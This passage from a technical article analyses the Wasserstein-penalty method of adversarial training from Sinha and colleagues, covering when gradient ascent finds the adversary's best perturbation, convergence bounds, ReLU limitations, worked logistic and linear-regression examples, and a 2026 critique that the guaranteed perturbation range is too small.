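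holds for every pair of inputs. If the loss has second derivatives, this means that all eigenvalues of its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input) lie between $-L$ and $L$. A positive eigenvalue means that the loss curves upward in some direction, like a valley, and a negative one means that it curves downward, like a hilltop.

Subtracting the penalty changes the Hessian in a very simple way. The second derivative of $\gamma\|z-z_0\|^2$ is $2\gamma$ in every direction, so the Hessian of the penalised objective is

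$$\nabla^2_{zz}\ell(\theta;z)-2\gamma I,$$

with eigenvalues between $-2\gamma-L$ and $-2\gamma+L$. If $\gamma>L/2$, they are all negative, and the objective curves downward everywhere by at least $2\gamma-L$. This is strong concavity, and a strongly concave function has exactly one maximum.

In a made-up one-dimensional example, the loss is $\ell(z)=1-\cos z$ and the data point is $z_0=0$, a minimum of the loss. The second derivative is $\cos z$, so $L=1$ and the threshold is $\gamma=1/2$. Above this threshold, the penalty outweighs anything the adversary could gain by moving, so its best choice is to stay at zero. At $\gamma=0.25$, the objective $1-\cos z-0.25z^2$ has two equally high maxima of 0.42, at about $z=1.9$ and $z=-1.9$. But gradient ascent from the data point doesn't move, because the gradient there is zero, and it returns a value of 0 at what is now a local minimum of the objective.

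The condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. $L$ also includes downward curvature, which only helps the search, and it is a worst case over all inputs, including ones that ascent never visits. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the condition approximately by computing the Hessian at each training point. This doesn't cover the points along the way to the maximum, though a large $\gamma$ keeps them close to the training point.

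The 2018 paper gives the condition as $\gamma\ge L$, with $\gamma-L$ as the amount of downward curvature. The factor of two comes from the cost. Sinha and colleagues assume only that the cost is 1-strongly convex, which means that it curves upward by at least 1 in every direction. Half the squared distance meets this exactly, while the squared distance, which they use in their experiments, curves upward by 2. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, give the condition for squared distance as $\gamma>L/2$. All formulas below use this version, so $2\gamma-L$ stands where the 2018 paper has $\gamma-L$. (The inequality also has to be strict, because at equality the guaranteed curvature is zero.)

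With some transport costs, the condition fails however large $\gamma$ is. One example is the square of the largest change in any pixel. Once one pixel has changed by 0.1, changing the others by up to 0.1 doesn't increase the penalty, so the penalty adds no curvature in those directions and cannot cancel the loss's upward curvature there. Sinha and colleagues note that their computational guarantee no longer holds for this cost, and they offer a heuristic instead. It takes a gradient step on the loss and then caps every pixel's change at a common limit computed from the sorted changes. This is much like PGD with a box whose size the penalty determines.

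### How fast ascent gets there

There is a convenient step size, $\eta=1/(2\gamma)$. With it, the terms in $z_k$ outside the gradient cancel and the ascent step becomes

$$z_{k+1}=z_0+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z_k).$$

A step from the maximum $z^\star$ leads nowhere, so $z^\star$ satisfies the same equation with $z^\star$ on both sides. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\|z_{k+1}-z^\star\|=\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z_k)-\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z^\star)\|\le\frac{L}{2\gamma}\|z_k-z^\star\|.$$

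Every step multiplies the remaining distance by at most $L/(2\gamma)$, which is below 1 exactly when $\gamma>L/2$.

No other fixed step size has a better guarantee. Uschmajew and Vandereycken (2021), in *A note on the optimal convergence rate of descent methods*, recall the general result for a function whose curvature lies between $\mu$ and $M$. The best fixed step is $2/(M+\mu)$, and it shrinks the distance by $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ each time, where $\kappa=M/\mu$ is the condition number. Here $M=2\gamma+L$ and $\mu=2\gamma-L$, so

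$$\kappa=\frac{2\gamma+L}{2\gamma-L},\qquad \frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1}=\frac{L}{2\gamma},$$

and the best step is again $1/(2\gamma)$. One doesn't have to know $L$ to use it. The error in the value of the objective shrinks by the square of the same factor.

| $\gamma$ | Condition number | Factor per step | Distance shrinks in 15 steps by | Steps for a thousandfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
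| $2L$ | 1.7 | 0.25 | about 1 billion | 5 |
| $L$ | 3 | 0.5 | about 33,000 | 10 |
| $0.55L$ | 21 | 0.91 | about 4 | 73 |
| $0.505L$ | 201 | 0.99 | about 1.2 | 695 |

So 15 steps are plenty at $\gamma=L$ and far too few at $0.55L$, although both satisfy the condition. These reductions are guaranteed minimums, and ascent may well do better on a particular image. The size of the guarantee also depends on how sharp the analysis is. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) derives the same factor after a cruder one, $\sqrt{\kappa/(\kappa+1)}$, which at $\gamma=L$ would guarantee only a ninefold reduction in 15 steps. The table does not describe the runs of Sinha and colleagues, at least in their experiment on synthetic data, where the step size shrank as $1/\sqrt t$.

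### Why the gradient at the perturbed image is the right one

Part 3 of the algorithm treats the perturbed image as a constant. But the adversary computes that image from $\theta$, so changing $\theta$ would change the image. Ignoring this dependence is not obviously valid.

Write $f(\theta,z)=\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$, so that the surrogate is $\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=f(\theta,z^\star(\theta))$. A small change in $\theta$ affects this value directly, and also indirectly by shifting $z^\star$. But $z^\star$ is a maximum, where the slope of $f$ in $z$ is zero, so a small shift of $z^\star$ changes the value only to second order. The direct effect is all that remains, and since the penalty does not contain $\theta$,

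$$\nabla_\theta\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;z^\star).$$

This is Danskin's theorem for the case of a single maximum. If the inner search is exact, the algorithm is therefore ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the average surrogate, because the expected gradient at a randomly drawn example equals the gradient of the average.

With several maxima, the surrogate can have a kink, where it has no gradient. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) states that, for adversarial training in general, the worst-case loss is differentiable if the maximiser is unique, and otherwise only a weaker property about subdifferentials holds. A subdifferential is the set of slopes that fit at a kink. For losses convex in the parameters, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) formally states that this set consists of all weighted averages of the gradients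 at the different maximisers.

The difference matters because Mądry and colleagues justified PGD adversarial training by a corollary of the theorem. According to the corollary, a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample showing that such a step can raise the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

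The cosine loss gives a simple example of this. With two added parameters, it becomes $\ell(\theta;z)=1-\cos z+\theta_1z+\theta_2$. Starting at $\theta=(0,0)$ with $\gamma=0.25$, the maxima are at $z=1.9$ and $z=-1.9$, and the gradients in $\theta$ there are $(1.9,1)$ and $(-1.9,1)$. Suppose the search returns the first maximum. A step of size $\alpha$ against its gradient lowers the loss at $z=1.9$ by about $4.6\alpha$ but raises it at $z=-1.9$ by about $2.6\alpha$. The adversary then switches to $z=-1.9$, and the surrogate goes up. Lowering $\theta_2$ alone would have reduced the loss at both points. Above $\gamma=1/2$ there is only one maximum, so the problem cannot arise.

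It isn't clear how much harm this does in practice. Latorre and colleagues built a method that looks for a true descent direction. On CIFAR10, it gained robustness faster early in training and was more stable than PGD. But PGD still performed better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling a layer's outputs), and the researchers say current theory cannot explain why.

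A result by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suggests part of an answer, though only for losses that are convex in $\theta$. If the gradients in $\theta$ are never longer than $G$, then after $H$ steps of gradient descent on the whole data set with a suitable step size, the average of the parameters $\bar\theta$ satisfies

$$F(\bar\theta)-F(\theta^\star)\le\frac{G\,\|\theta^0-\theta^\star\|}{\sqrt H}+\text{the adversary's average error},$$

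where $F$ is the average surrogate, $\theta^\star$ minimises it, and the adversary's error is how far its perturbations fall short of the highest penalised loss. Nothing here requires a single maximum. In a convex problem a step can raise the loss and still bring the parameters closer to the best ones, so the average improves anyway. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues expect something similar near the local minima of non-convex losses, but they don't prove it.

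Training therefore needs, above all, an adversary that comes close to the global maximum, and $\gamma>L/2$ makes it possible to find one with little computation. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to PGD adversarial training, which solves the inner problem inexactly, but that the method works well empirically against the perturbations it trains on. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) cautions that people usually stop the inner search early, and that a result far from the maximum can send the parameters in a misleading direction. Strong concavity lets one quantify that risk.

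### How the guarantees depend on the margin

Sinha and colleagues' analysis has three more constants besides $L$. $L_{\theta\theta}$ limits how fast the gradient in $\theta$ changes with the parameters, $L_{\theta z}$ how fast it changes with the input, and $L_{z\theta}$ how fast the gradient in $z$ changes with the parameters. Their Lemma 1 states that under strong concavity the surrogate is differentiable, with the gradient given above, and that

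$$\|z^\star(\theta)-z^\star(\theta')\|\le\frac{L_{z\theta}}{2\gamma-L}\|\theta-\theta'\|,$$

$$\|\nabla\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)-\nabla\phi_\gamma(\theta';z_0)\|\le L_\phi\|\theta-\theta'\|,\qquad L_\phi=L_{\theta\theta}+\frac{L_{\theta z}L_{z\theta}}{2\gamma-L}.$$

The first bound limits how far the adversary's chosen image can move when $\theta$ changes to $\theta'$. This change shifts the objective's slope at the old maximum from zero to at most $L_{z\theta}\|\theta-\theta'\|$. Since the objective curves downward by at least $2\gamma-L$, the new maximum lies within $L_{z\theta}\|\theta-\theta'\|/(2\gamma-L)$ of the old one. The second bound follows from the first because the surrogate's gradient depends on both $\theta$ and the adversary's image.

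Both bounds go to infinity as $\gamma$ falls to $L/2$, and the cosine example shows that this growth can actually occur. There, $L_{z\theta}=1$ and the maximum moves at a rate of exactly $1/(2\gamma-1)$ as $\theta_1$ passes through zero, which is 1 at $\gamma=1$ and 10 at $\gamma=0.55$.

Theorem 2 turns this into a guarantee for the whole training run. Let $\Delta_F$ be an upper bound on how far the average surrogate $F$ can fall from its starting value, and let $\sigma^2$ bound the variance of the gradient from a single example. With the constant step size $\alpha=\sqrt{2\Delta_F/(L_\phi\sigma^2T)}$, after $T$ steps,

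$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_\phi\Delta_F}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta z}^2}{2\gamma-L}\,\tau .$$

The left side is the average squared gradient. If it is small, most steps happen at nearly stationary points, where the surrogate is almost flat, but these points may not be the best parameters. The rate of $1/\sqrt T$ is standard for smooth non-convex problems. Halving the bound on the squared gradient takes four times as many steps, and halving the bound on the gradient itself takes sixteen times as many. Sinha and colleagues note that if the loss is convex in $\theta$, the problem can be solved efficiently, also at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

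The last term comes from the inexact inner search. If the objective at $\hat z$ is $\tau$ below its maximum, strong concavity implies that $\hat z$ is within $\sqrt{2\tau/(2\gamma-L)}$ of $z^\star$, and the squared error in the gradient is at most $L_{\theta z}^2$ times the square of that distance. The term does not depend on $T$, so further training neither reduces it nor increases it. Sinha and colleagues conclude that approximate maximisation has limited effects.

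That is fair when $\gamma$ is well above the threshold. As $\gamma$ falls from $L$ to $0.55L$, the coefficient of $\tau$ grows tenfold, and $\tau$ also grows because ascent is slower. Fifteen ascent steps reduce the error in value by a factor of about a billion at $\gamma=L$, but only about 17 at $\gamma=0.55L$. For the same initial error, the guaranteed floor is about 600 million times higher at $0.55L$. The part of $L_\phi$ that depends on $\gamma$ also grows tenfold, so training may need up to ten times as many parameter updates to reach the same bound.

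Boţ and Böhm (2022), in *Alternating proximal-gradient steps for (stochastic) nonconvex-concave minimax problems*, cite the penalised objective as an example of a problem that becomes strongly concave on the maximising side when $\gamma$ is large enough. In their comparison of algorithms for such problems, the bounds for stochastic methods grow with the cube of the condition number, so a sevenfold rise, as from 3 to 21, multiplies them by 343. The bounds for the best deterministic methods, which run an inner loop, grow only with its square root, a factor of about 2.6 here. These are upper bounds, and actual running times may differ less.

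Even with an exact inner search, Theorem 2 may not apply to a real network. It assumes that the same constants hold for all real parameter vectors, which is not true of neural networks. For example, doubling all the weights in the first layer doubles every slope with respect to the input and quadruples the largest curvature. A value of $\gamma$ that satisfies the condition at the start of training can therefore violate it later, so the theorem applies only if the weights stay in a region where the constants hold.

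### Why ReLU networks fall outside the theory

A ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its slope differs by 1 between two inputs on either side of zero, however close they are. No finite $L$ can therefore satisfy the inequality that defines it, so no $\gamma$ exceeds $L/2$.

The search can fail when the loss is a single ReLU, $\ell(z)=\max(0,z)$, and a data point $z_0$ lies slightly below zero. The loss is flat there, so gradient ascent stays at $z_0$, where the penalized loss is 0. Moving across the kink to $z_0+1/(2\gamma)$ would give a penalized loss of $z_0+1/(4\gamma)$, which is positive whenever $z_0$ lies between $-1/(4\gamma)$ and 0. Ascent therefore misses the worst perturbation for every data point in this interval. The interval narrows as $\gamma$ grows but never disappears, so a ReLU network with a large penalty may still behave well on most of its data,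 but without a guarantee.

In Lemma 2, Sinha and colleagues also prove that, for a large class of ReLU networks, some choice of weights makes it NP-hard to find the largest loss within a box, where each coordinate of the perturbation has its own lower and upper limit. The proof uses a construction by Katz and colleagues to encode 3-SAT (deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three terms) as the question of whether any perturbation in the box raises the loss to at least $b$. Computing the maximum loss is at least as hard as answering this question, because the answer follows from comparing the maximum with $b$.

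The lemma shows only that the search is hard for some weights, and the weights that training produces may not be among them. Sinha and colleagues also cite it for the penalised search, but the proof covers only boxes, which are the threat model of PGD. A smooth network's objective can also have many peaks when $\gamma$ is below $L/2$, but smoothness makes $L$ finite, so the difficulty disappears once $\gamma$ is large enough.

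The remedy is to change the activation function. The exponential linear unit (ELU) leaves positive inputs unchanged, like a ReLU, but turns a negative input $x$ into $e^x-1$. Its slope on the negative side is $e^x$, which rises smoothly to 1 at zero, matching the slope on the positive side. The second derivative still jumps from 1 to 0 there, but the theory only requires a limit on how fast the slope changes. ELUs also have a scale factor in front of $e^x-1$, which must be 1 to avoid a kink at zero. Sigmoids, which are smooth everywhere, work too. Sinha and colleagues conclude that smooth networks may be preferable for guaranteed robustness. They do not claim that such networks are always more accurate or more robust, and the theory gives no reason to think so. A smooth network can also have a very large $L$, in which case it would need an equally large penalty.

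### What training cost in 2018

An ordinary training step computes one gradient, with respect to the parameters. WRM with 15 ascent steps computes 15 more with respect to the image, which suggests that training would take about 16 times as long. Sinha and colleagues measured only 5 to 10 times as long with their simple TensorFlow implementation. They don't explain the difference, but an ascent step can skip the gradients of the weights, and some work, such as loading the data, happens only once per update.

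PGD adversarial training takes about as long as distributionally robust training because both need the same kind of gradient at each step, and Sinha and colleagues gave all the iterative methods in their comparison 15 steps. The penalty replaces a projection onto a ball with a subtraction, which hardly changes the running time. The guarantees therefore require no more computation than PGD, as long as $\gamma$ is far enough above $L/2$ for 15 steps to suffice.

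Single-loop methods could need less computation per update. Boţ and Böhm analyse a scheme that alternates one descent step with one ascent step and carries the adversary's position over between rounds. They prove that it converges when the outer problem is non-convex and the inner problem is concave or strongly concave, even with stochastic gradients. Using this scheme for adversarial training on a large data set would require storing a current perturbation for every example, and each would go out of date while the model trained on the other examples.

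## Why a large penalty allows only small perturbations

With $\gamma$ above $L/2$, gradient ascent quickly finds the adversary's best perturbation. That perturbation is also small, because a penalty strong enough to remove the extra peaks also outweighs the gain in loss from moving far. Its size depends on the steepness and curvature of the loss.

### The longest possible move

At the maximum, the loss gradient equals $2\gamma$ times the displacement. If no loss gradient with respect to the input is longer than $G$, then

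$$\|z^\star-z_0\|=\frac{\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z^\star)\|}{2\gamma}\le\frac{G}{2\gamma}<\frac{G}{L}.$$

The first inequality holds for every $\gamma$. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove it in an appendix. The second inequality requires $\gamma>L/2$. So whenever the guarantee applies, the adversary moves every image by less than $G/L$, and the achieved radius, an average of squared distances, stays below $G^2/L^2$.

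The ratio $G/L$ is a distance. The gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so it can grow from zero to length $G$ only over a distance of at least $G/L$. Under the guarantee, the adversary cannot move far enough for the loss to go from flat to its steepest slope.

Flattening the model raises $G/L$. For example, halving a network's first-layer weights reduces the curvature more than the slope, so $G/L$ doubles. But the flatter network also responds less to the differences between classes, so it may become less accurate or less confident. Rescaling the loss leaves $G/L$ unchanged, since multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies both $G$ and $L$ by 10.

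A finite $G$ is a realistic assumption for a classifier with fixed weights, because cross-entropy rises at most linearly as the network's outputs get worse, and the common activation functions, including ELUs, have bounded slopes.

Most images move much less than $G/L$. Let $g$ be the length of the loss gradient at the data point itself. On the way from $z_0$ to $z^\star$, the gradient of the penalised objective falls from length $g$ to zero. When $\gamma>L/2$, it changes by at least $2\gamma-L$ and at most $2\gamma+L$ per unit of distance, so

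$$\frac{g}{2\gamma+L}\le\|z^\star-z_0\|\le\frac{g}{2\gamma-L}.$$

An image that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence usually has a small $g$, and the adversary then hardly moves it.

### The surrogate becomes a gradient penalty

The short moves limit how much the adversary can raise the loss. Within a distance $d$ of the data point, the loss differs from its linear approximation by at most $Ld^2/2$. The adversary can therefore gain at most $gd+Ld^2/2-\gamma d^2$ by moving a distance $d$, and at least $gd-Ld^2/2-\gamma d^2$ by moving straight along the gradient. Maximising both expressions over $d$ gives

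$$\ell(\theta;z_0)+\frac{g^2}{4\gamma+2L}\;\le\;\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)\;\le\;\ell(\theta;z_0)+\frac{g^2}{4\gamma-2L}.$$

For large $\gamma$, the two bounds nearly coincide, and the surrogate is approximately the ordinary loss plus $g^2/(4\gamma)$. At $\gamma=10L$, this extra term is accurate to within about 5%. Training on the surrogate then amounts to ordinary training with a mild penalty on the squared length of the input gradient, and the penalty's coefficient, $1/(4\gamma)$, goes to zero as $\gamma$ grows.

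The amount by which the surrogate exceeds the ordinary loss also has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the gradient at the data point. The loss rises by at most $Gd$ over a distance $d$, so this excess is at most the maximum of $Gd-\gamma d^2$, which is $G^2/(4\gamma)$. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also use this bound. Under the guarantee, the bound is below $G^2/(2L)$.

A small prescribed radius $\varepsilon$, measured as a distance (so $\varepsilon=\sqrt\rho$), instead adds about $\varepsilon$ times the root-mean-square gradient, as in the first-order formula of Bai and colleagues. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier theorem showing that the formula's error is of order $\varepsilon^2$. The theorem requires that the difference between the gradients at two inputs grow at most linearly with the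 distance between them, and it guarantees the formula only below some unspecified radius.

The two penalties are consistent at a large fixed $\gamma$. The achieved radius, measured as a distance, is then about $s/(2\gamma)$, where $s$ is the root-mean-square gradient, and the theorem gives a rise in the loss of $s^2/(2\gamma)$. The transport cost offsets half of this rise, $s^2/(4\gamma)$, and the other half is the extra term in the surrogate.

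### An example with one data point

Take a logistic classifier with one input, a weight of 4 and the loss

$$\ell(z)=\log\big(1+e^{-4z}\big).$$

The classifier is right when $z$ is positive, and its decision boundary is at 0. The data point is $z_0=1$, where the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 98.2% and the loss is 0.018.

The slope of this loss is $-4/(1+e^{4z})$, so $G=4$. The second derivative is $16p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. It is largest at the boundary, where $p=1/2$, so $L=4$. The guarantee therefore holds only for $\gamma>2$, and every move is then shorter than $G/L=1$, which happens to equal the distance from the data point to the boundary.

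The adversary stays far from the boundary. At $\gamma=2$, where the objective still has a single maximum, the loss and penalty balance when $4/(1+e^{4-4d})=4d$, which gives $d=0.019$. The surrogate is 0.0188, about 4% above the ordinary loss. The gradient-penalty formula gives the same surrogate value to four decimal places.

To see what happens at smaller values of $\gamma$, write $1+e^{-4z}$ as $e^{-2z}(e^{2z}+e^{-2z})$. The penalised objective then becomes

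$$\log\big(e^{2z}+e^{-2z}\big)-\gamma(z^2+1)+2(\gamma-1)z.$$

Changing the sign of $z$ affects only the last term. This term is larger for positive $z$ if $\gamma$ is above 1, so the best destination is on the correct side of the boundary, but it is on the wrong side if $\gamma$ is below 1. At $\gamma=1$ the term vanishes, and the objective has two equal maxima, at $z$ of about 0.958 and $-0.958$. Between them, it falls to $-0.31$ at the boundary.

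| $\gamma$ | Ascent from $z_0=1$ stops at | Surrogate found by ascent | Highest maximum at | True surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.981 | 0.0188 | 0.981 | 0.0188 |
| 1 | 0.958 | 0.0197 | 0.958 and −0.958 | 0.0197 |
| 0.9 | 0.952 | 0.0199 | −1.204 | 0.452 |
| 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.0220 | −3.000 | 4.000 |

At $\gamma=0.9$, gradient ascent from the data point stops near 0.95 and returns a surrogate of 0.02, while the true value is about 0.45. The user could not detect this error from the search, because the gradient is zero and the curvature is downward where ascent stops, and more steps or a smaller step size would end at the same point.

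The condition $\gamma>L/2$ is stricter than necessary for this data point. A second maximum appears only when $\gamma$ falls below about 1.19, and it exceeds the first only when $\gamma$ falls below 1. But lowering $\gamma$ from 2 to 1 gains little, because the adversary's move grows only from 0.019 to 0.042.

Training on the wrong maximum also moves the weight in the wrong direction. If we treat the weight 4 as a parameter $w$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-wz})$. At $\gamma=0.9$, its derivative with respect to $w$ is $-0.02$ at the point that ascent finds and $+1.19$ at the true worst point. Training on the point from ascent therefore slightly increases $w$ and makes the classifier steeper, whereas training on the true worst point would reduce $w$, with a gradient almost 60 times as large.

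This loss is easy to maximise under a fixed limit per image, whatever the size of the limit. The loss rises steadily as $z$ falls, so ascent steps in the direction of the gradient's sign, each followed by projection, soon reach the edge of the interval, where the loss is highest. Subtracting the penalty creates the valley, which makes the penalised problem hard below the threshold. With deep networks, either formulation can have several peaks.

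### Which points can cross the boundary

The same algebra works for a logistic classifier with any weight $w$. Its curvature constant is $L=w^2/4$ and its steepest slope is $G=w$, so $G/L=4/w$. A point at distance $z_0$ on the correct side of the boundary stays there if $2\gamma z_0>w/2$. Under the guarantee, $\gamma$ is above $w^2/8$, so the point stays on the correct side whenever $wz_0\ge2$.

At $wz_0=2$, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. A penalty that satisfies $\gamma>L/2$ therefore keeps the adversary from pushing a point across the boundary if the classifier gives the point's correct label a probability of at least 88%. The same holds for logistic regression with many inputs, where $w$ is the length of the weight vector and $z_0$ is the distance to the boundary, because the adversary gains nothing by moving in any direction other than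 along the weight vector.

Reducing the weight lets the adversary move points farther, but the classifier becomes less certain at the same rate. With $w=1$, the adversary can move a point almost 4 units. The classifier then gives the point at $z_0=1$ a probability of only 73%, and the adversary can move it across the boundary.

For confident points, the guarantee can require a much larger penalty than the one at which an attack first succeeds. The adversary starts to push a point across the decision boundary when $\gamma$ falls to $w/(4z_0)$, provided $wz_0>2$, while the guarantee requires $\gamma>w^2/8$. The second threshold is $wz_0/2$ times the first, a factor of 2 in the example and 10 for a point with $wz_0=20$. No comparable rule holds for deep networks in general, because their gradients change direction as well as size, but the bound $G/L$ still applies.

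### Radii that need a split

With a single data point, the achieved radius is the squared distance the adversary moves it. At $\gamma=1$, the two tied maxima are 0.042 and 1.958 away from the data point, so the radii are 0.0018 and 3.83. If the adversary always moves the point to the highest maximum, the radius jumps from 0.0018 to 3.83 as $\gamma$ falls past 1, and no other penalty produces a radius in between. The loss here is smooth, so such a jump can occur without the discontinuity in the earlier example.

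An adversary with a prescribed radius of 1 has to split the point. About 26% of its probability goes to $-0.958$ and the rest to 0.958, which uses up the budget exactly:

$$0.26\times3.83+0.74\times0.0018\approx1.$$

The expected loss is then 1.02. Moving the whole point a distance of 1, to the boundary, would have the same transport cost but give a loss of only 0.69. For every radius between 0.0018 and 3.83, the distribution with the highest expected loss splits its probability between the same two places, and the best $\gamma$ in the duality formula is 1.

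Gradient ascent leaves an even wider gap. The maximum near the data point remains until $\gamma$ falls to about 0.38, and ascent keeps returning it although a far better one exists. Until then, ascent moves the point by at most about 0.26. Once the nearby maximum disappears, ascent moves to the other one, more than 5 units away. Someone who gradually lowered $\gamma$ to strengthen the adversary would see almost no change for a long time and then a very large one.

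A large data set makes the jumps smaller, because different points switch at different penalties and each switch changes the average only slightly. With $w=4$, for example, a point at distance 0.8 switches at $\gamma=1.25$ and one at distance 1.25 switches at $\gamma=0.8$. Mehrabi and colleagues study the extreme case, a linear classifier on two Gaussian classes, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With squared distance as the cost, the adversary moves only the correctly classified points within $1/\sqrt\gamma$ of the boundary. Since the data contain points at every distance, the achieved radius grows smoothly as $\gamma$ falls. In the logistic case, though, points with $wz_0>2$ switch only at penalties below $L/2$, so ascent is not guaranteed to find the intermediate radii they produce.

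Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which we can tell that ascent has failed without knowing the true maxima. The loss has two elongated bumps, the penalty is 3, and the data points are $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Ascent moves the first to $(2.17,1.98)$ and the second to $(-3.96,-2.00)$. If the points exchanged destinations, the resulting distribution and its expected loss would stay the same, but the sum of the squared distances would fall from 36.6 to 28.0. An optimal adversary reaches its distribution with the smallest possible sum, so at least one of the two searches has missed its maximum.

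Passing this test does not prove that ascent has succeeded. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also prove that, with one input variable and small enough steps, ascent keeps the points in order, so exchanging them cannot reduce the transport cost. The logistic example has one input variable, and ascent still misses the maximum.

### Linear regression has no such limit

The bound $G/L$ is useful only if $G$ is finite. In linear regression with squared loss it isn't, and Mehrabi and colleagues work out the whole adversarial problem in closed form. The model predicts $y$ as $x^\top\theta$, and its residual at the data point is $r=y-x^\top\theta$. The best the adversary can do with a move of length $d$ is to shift $x$ along $\theta$ in the direction that makes the error worse. The residual then grows from $|r|$ to $|r|+d\|\theta\|$, and the adversary maximises

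$$\big(|r|+d\|\theta\|\big)^2-\gamma d^2.$$

If $\gamma$ is below $\|\theta\|^2$, this grows without limit and the surrogate is infinite. If $\gamma$ is above $\|\theta\|^2$, the best move and the surrogate are

$$d=\frac{|r|\,\|\theta\|}{\gamma-\|\theta\|^2},\qquad \phi_\gamma=\frac{\gamma r^2}{\gamma-\|\theta\|^2}.$$

The curvature constant is $L=2\|\theta\|^2$, so the point at which the surrogate becomes finite is exactly the threshold $L/2$. Above it the adversary has a single best move, which becomes arbitrarily long as $\gamma$ approaches $\|\theta\|^2$. Every radius is therefore within reach of the guarantee, provided that at least one residual is nonzero. For a radius $\varepsilon$, again measured as a distance, the best penalty and the worst-case risk are

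$$\gamma^\star=\|\theta\|^2+\frac{\|\theta\|\sqrt R}{\varepsilon},\qquad \big(\sqrt R+\varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2,$$

where $R$ is the ordinary mean squared error. The table gives the results for $\|\theta\|=1$ and $R=1$, where the threshold is 1. Its last column adds only the gradient penalty for small radii to the ordinary risk.

| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Best $\gamma$ | Worst-case risk | Gradient-penalty estimate |
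|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.21 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 121 | 21 |

The guarantee still holds at a radius of 10, although the adversary is then far too strong for the gradient-penalty approximation to apply. Unlike in the logistic example, the slope of the squared loss keeps rising as the error grows, so lowering the penalty slightly always lets the adversary move a point farther. The slope of the logistic loss levels off at 4, so once a point is well inside the wrong side, moving it farther adds a constant amount of loss per unit of distance, and the penalty soon outweighs that gain.

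A model trained for a large radius may still be useless. For data from a linear model with uncorrelated, unit-variance inputs and Gaussian noise, Mehrabi and colleagues show that the parameters with the best trade-off between ordinary and worst-case risk are either a shrunken version of the true ones or zero. If the true weight vector has length 1 and the noise has variance 1, the derivative of the worst-case risk at zero shows that zero is the best choice for every radius of about 0.71 or more, so the trained model makes the same prediction for every input.

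### Is the guaranteed range too small to be useful?

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues consider the limit on movement a basic defect of the 2018 method. They argue that a penalty large enough for strong concavity keeps the adversarial examples so close to the training data that the adversarial risk "degenerates toward the empirical risk". The condition that makes the problem tractable thus undermines the robustness the method is supposed to provide. They say that, in practice, a reasonably strong adversary needs a penalty well below the curvature constant, and that the search is non-concave unless the penalty is "astronomically large".

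The first part of this criticism is right for large penalties, because the moves and the gap between the surrogate and the ordinary loss both shrink in proportion to $1/\gamma$. It is less accurate for penalties near the threshold, where the effect depends heavily on which points the data contain. In the logistic example with $\gamma=2$, the surrogate exceeds the ordinary loss by 0.0007 at $z_0=1$, by 1.33 at the boundary and by 1.98 at $z_0=-1$, where the classifier is confidently wrong. Training on these surrogates differs a good deal from ordinary training when many points are near the boundary or misclassified.

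However, networks usually end up fitting most of their training data with high confidence, and the surrogate has little effect on such points. The achieved radius is positive for any loss that responds to the data, but this does little to answer the criticism, because a move of 0.02 towards a boundary at distance 1 also gives a positive radius.

Sinha and colleagues conceded much of this from the start. They say that a large penalty corresponds to less robustness, and that with large adversarial budgets their method becomes a heuristic like the others. They call it an important open question how to efficiently train systems that are certifiably secure against such budgets. They argue that protection against imperceptible changes is worth having on its own.

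Sinha and colleagues also doubt that the usual attacks are a sensible test when perturbations are large. They observe that an attack that limits only the largest change to any pixel (the infinity norm) can make an image unrecognisable to people if the limit is large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 lets the attack turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. An attack that limits the sum of all changes can instead concentrate on a few critical regions and leave the rest intact. Sinha and colleagues expect that progress on large perturbations may require moving beyond the infinity norm. They train against Euclidean perturbations because they think it reasonable, in most scenarios, to defend against an adversary who changes influential features more than others.

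This is a good argument against very large infinity-norm budgets, but it leaves out a wide range of attacks that are visible but leave the image recognizable. For example, people can easily see a sticker on a road sign and still read the sign. The sticker is a large perturbation of a small region, much like the concentrated attacks that Sinha and colleagues consider more relevant, and a bound of $G/L$ on the Euclidean distance may well exclude it.

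The argument also does not answer the 2026 criticism, which does not depend on large budgets or on the infinity norm. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues test their image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with Euclidean perturbations of length up to 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 numbers, changes each by 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit file. Most people would not notice it. The two groups therefore disagree about whether the guaranteed range covers even the small perturbations that the 2018 method was designed for.

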